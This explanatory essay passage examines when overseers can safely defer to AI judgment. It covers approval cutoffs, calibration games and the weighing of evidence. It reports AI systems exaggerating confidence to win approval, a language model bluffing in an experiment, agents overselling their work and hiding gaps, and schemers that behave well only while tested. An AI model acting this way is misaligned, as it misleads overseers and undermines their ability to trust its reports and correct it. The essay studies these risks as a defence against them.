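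*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, applies this kind of reasoning to the largest decisions, such as how to manage the risks of AI itself. Redwood expects that avoiding deference will become increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves. If people are rushed and cannot get more time, it thinks almost complete deference to AIs is probably the best strategy available, despite "huge risks". It would much prefer more time for safety work.

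An overseer is right to compare the risks of deferring with those of refusing, but anyone who wants to defer can exaggerate the danger of refusing. The overseer should ask for as much evidence about that danger as about the AI, and should include delay and partial deference among the alternatives. But an overseer who demands 3,000 cases without an error from the AI should remember that their own unaided judgment has probably never passed such a test.

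### When the AI gains from approval

An AI agent that asks for permission to act may have an incentive to get it. Its training may reward it for accurate forecasts and also for completing tasks, which it can do only with permission. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, work out what such an agent would report and how an overseer can allow for this incentive.

Let p be the probability that an action will succeed, which the AI knows, and let r be the probability it reports. The overseer should approve actions above a break-even probability. If a success is worth 1 unit, a failure costs 4 and a refusal is worth nothing, the break-even probability is 0.8. The AI's training uses the Brier score, so misreporting costs the AI (r − p)² on average. Suppose approval is worth 0.01 to the AI in the same units. The AI then chooses r to maximise

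(0.01 if the overseer approves) − (r − p)².

If the overseer approves every report of 0.8 or more, an AI with a true probability of 0.75 benefits from reporting 0.8. It loses 0.05² = 0.0025 by exaggerating and gains 0.01 from the approval. The AI benefits from exaggerating any true probability between 0.7 and 0.8, so the overseer approves all those actions, which do more harm than good on average.

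The remedy is to raise the cutoff until an AI at the break-even probability would gain nothing by exaggerating:

cutoff = break-even + √prize = 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9.

| True probability | Report, cutoff 0.8 | Decision | Report, cutoff 0.9 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Refuse | 0.65 | Refuse |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | Approve | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 0.79 | 0.80 | Approve | 0.79 | Refuse |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Approve | 0.90 | Approve |
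| 0.95 | 0.95 | Approve | 0.95 | Approve |

With the higher cutoff, the overseer approves exactly the actions whose true probability is above 0.8. If the true probability is 0.79, the AI would lose 0.11² = 0.0121 by reporting 0.9 to reach the cutoff, which is more than the prize. The AI still exaggerates when the true probability is between 0.8 and 0.9, but the overseer wants to approve those actions.

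Lovén and Tarkoma prove that changing the approval rule alone cannot give the overseer both perfect sorting and honest reports. Reports stay honest only if the rule ignores them. The chance of approval does not have to jump suddenly. In this example, it could rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.85 to certainty at 0.9, but any slower rise would make some decisions wrong. The right cutoff depends on the scoring rule, so 0.9 would be wrong for log loss, but it does not depend on how common good and bad actions are.

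If the prize is larger than (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, no cutoff works, because an AI can be below the break-even probability of 0.8 and still gain by reporting 1. The overseer can then reduce the expected prize by approving only a random share of reports. With a prize of 0.08, approving a random half of the reports of 1 and refusing all other reports would again exclude every action below 0.8, but it would also refuse half of the good actions.

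To set the right cutoff, the overseer must know the size of the prize. If they set it at 0.9 but the prize is 0.0225, the AI will exaggerate by up to 0.15, and the overseer will approve actions with a true probability as low as 0.75. If the prize is only 0.0025, they will refuse good actions with a true probability between 0.80 and 0.85. The prize comes from the AI's training, which the overseer may know little about.

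The model also covers only a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome. It scores the AI on every report, even those for refused actions, whose outcomes usually stay unknown. It protects only the overseer who sets the cutoff. Someone else with a break-even probability of 0.85 could not tell an action with a probability of 0.81 from one with a probability of 0.89, because the AI reports 0.90 for both. Giving several overseers the same probability therefore works less well when one of them also controls what the AI may do.

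### Reputation without scoring

Users rarely score an AI's forecasts, so an AI that exaggerates may risk only its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can pay an AI a fee to attempt a task or do the task herself at a higher cost. The AI earns the fee even if it fails, and the user does not know whether it is honest or strategic.

In their two-round version, they prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because a strategic AI would always have a reason to depart from it. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the AI could bluff without harming its reputation.

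Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the AI's role and told it whether it would probably complete or probably fail each task. The model bluffed by claiming high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The researchers also gave the model real maths questions and compared its confidence inside the game with what it reported when asked directly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 9.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The game doubled that gap to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less informative. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, and the accuracy of answers with at least 90% confidence fell from 86.8% to 74.0%.

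Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the reporting they measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest AI. Even a user who knew exactly how the AI misreported could recover only 29% of that loss. She could trust every confident report less, but she could not tell which ones were bluffs, just as recalibration cannot restore lost resolution. The exaggeration in Lovén and Tarkoma's model does not cause this loss because the AI gives the same report only for actions that all deserve approval.

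The experiment used one model, a simulated user and explicit incentives, so it does not show how often AI systems in real use have a reason to exaggerate. But an overseer can use the same method by asking for some forecasts that approval depends on and others that nothing depends on. A consistent difference between the two would suggest that the AI has a reason to exaggerate, provided it cannot tell that it is being tested. Detecting exaggeration from outcomes alone is slower, and Lovén and Tarkoma note that an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect.

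### Errors where the stakes are highest

An AI can have an accurate record and still make most of its mistakes where they do the most damage. Suppose that, of the 500 changes marked 0.02, 25 affect the hospital's drug-dosing system, where a harmful change does 200 units of damage instead of 20. Ten of the 500 are harmful, as forecast, but 8 of those 10 affect the drug-dosing system.

An overseer who multiplied the average risk of 0.02 by the average loss of 29 units would expect each release to cost 0.58 units, less than the cost of holding. The actual figure is 3.28, because

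average cost = average risk × average loss + covariance of risk and loss,

and the covariance, which measures how far risk and loss rise together, is 2.70. Releasing all 500 changes would cost 1,640 units, compared with 500 for holding them. Holding only the 25 dosing changes would bring the cost down to 65.

An ordinary reliability diagram would not show the problem. The overseer could detect it by weighting each case by its possible loss. The forecasts imply a total loss of 290 units on these 500 changes, but the actual loss is 1,640.

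The extreme case is a scheming AI, which covertly pursues a goal of its own. Such an AI might give excellent advice until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. A clean record on small decisions would then be as likely from a schemer as from a trustworthy AI (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even 3,000 good answers should not reassure the overseer.

### Advice that nobody can check

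With some advice, overseers never learn whether it was right, or they learn too late for it to help. An AI might advise a government on how to respond to a rival's AI programme, or propose a theory of how to make its successors safe. Nobody can try each option a thousand times, and by the time anyone noticed a serious mistake, it might be impossible to correct.

Human ratings can substitute for outcomes, but an AI may learn to earn good ratings without doing good work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents often oversold their work and hid its gaps, mostly on large tasks that were hard to check. Reviewers' ratings sometimes had surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because agents that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since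 replaced. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree.

In its essay on deference, Redwood Research suggests several things that could stand in for a track record:

| Test | What it could show | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research in a field that people can check, such as string theory | Whether the AI makes real progress on its own | The AI may already know the results |
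| Smaller pieces of the real work | Skill in the subject that matters | The pieces may be easier than the whole |
| Reproducing unpublished research | Whether the AI can reach findings it has not read | Suitable research may be scarce |
| Exams on narrow problems | Particular skills and habits of judgment | Long projects may need other skills |
| Traps that make cheating easy | Some kinds of misconduct | The AI may recognise the trap |
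| Forecasting, for an AI with no training in it | Whether it applies its abilities to a new problem | Strategic advice involves more than prediction |

Redwood Research also proposes varying the quality of oversight. Suppose a developer trains one version of an AI with reviewers who spend an hour on each answer, and another with reviewers who spend a month. Other experts then examine both versions' work for a month. If the first version is just as reliable as the second, its good behaviour probably does not depend on reviewers catching every error, and may extend to work that would take years to check. If the first version is worse, it has probably learned to make mistakes that hurried reviewers miss.

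These tests would give an overseer some evidence, but Redwood Research itself does not expect them to provide high assurance. It also assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately. An AI that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them could pass them all.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that using AIs to research the safety of their own successors could fail even if the AIs aren't scheming. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss. Success on easier tasks might carry over to harder ones, but nobody can measure this without a way to judge performance on the harder tasks.

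They also warn about combining evidence. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a new AI is safe, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. If the results are independent, the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to about one in 1,000. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would lower the chance only to one in three. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

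One reply on the forum LessWrong, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, objects that people already give less weight to work from sources they trust less, so an overseer who knows that some AI research is bad will not become as confident as Bowkis and colleagues fear. The point about overconfidence is fair, but the overseer still has to know how much less weight to give AI research, and giving all of it less weight cannot separate the good results from the bad. The reply accepts that people may not know which work is bad.

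Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He suggests starting with safety research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using a great deal of it to help automate the rest. The early work can build a track record, but it still leaves a gap between the research that people can check and the conceptual research that they cannot. Carlsmith agrees that somebody must find a way to evaluate that conceptual research.

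Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying that gap on problems whose answers someone else knows. Non-experts could supervise an AI on questions that experts can mark, or an AI could work on research problems that people solved after its training data ended. An overseer could then measure how often convincing advice is wrong and whether a given method of review helps. The results would be most relevant to advice on similar problems.

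In the meantime, an overseer can defer to an AI on only some tasks. Redwood Research describes arrangements in which people rely on AIs for some work and keep other work, such as strategic decisions, for themselves. An overseer could let an AI write and run experiments, whose results people can repeat, but still decide whether those results justify releasing a more powerful system. The overseer would take longer to decide and might decide badly, but a mistake in the AI's judgment would not be enough to determine the outcome.
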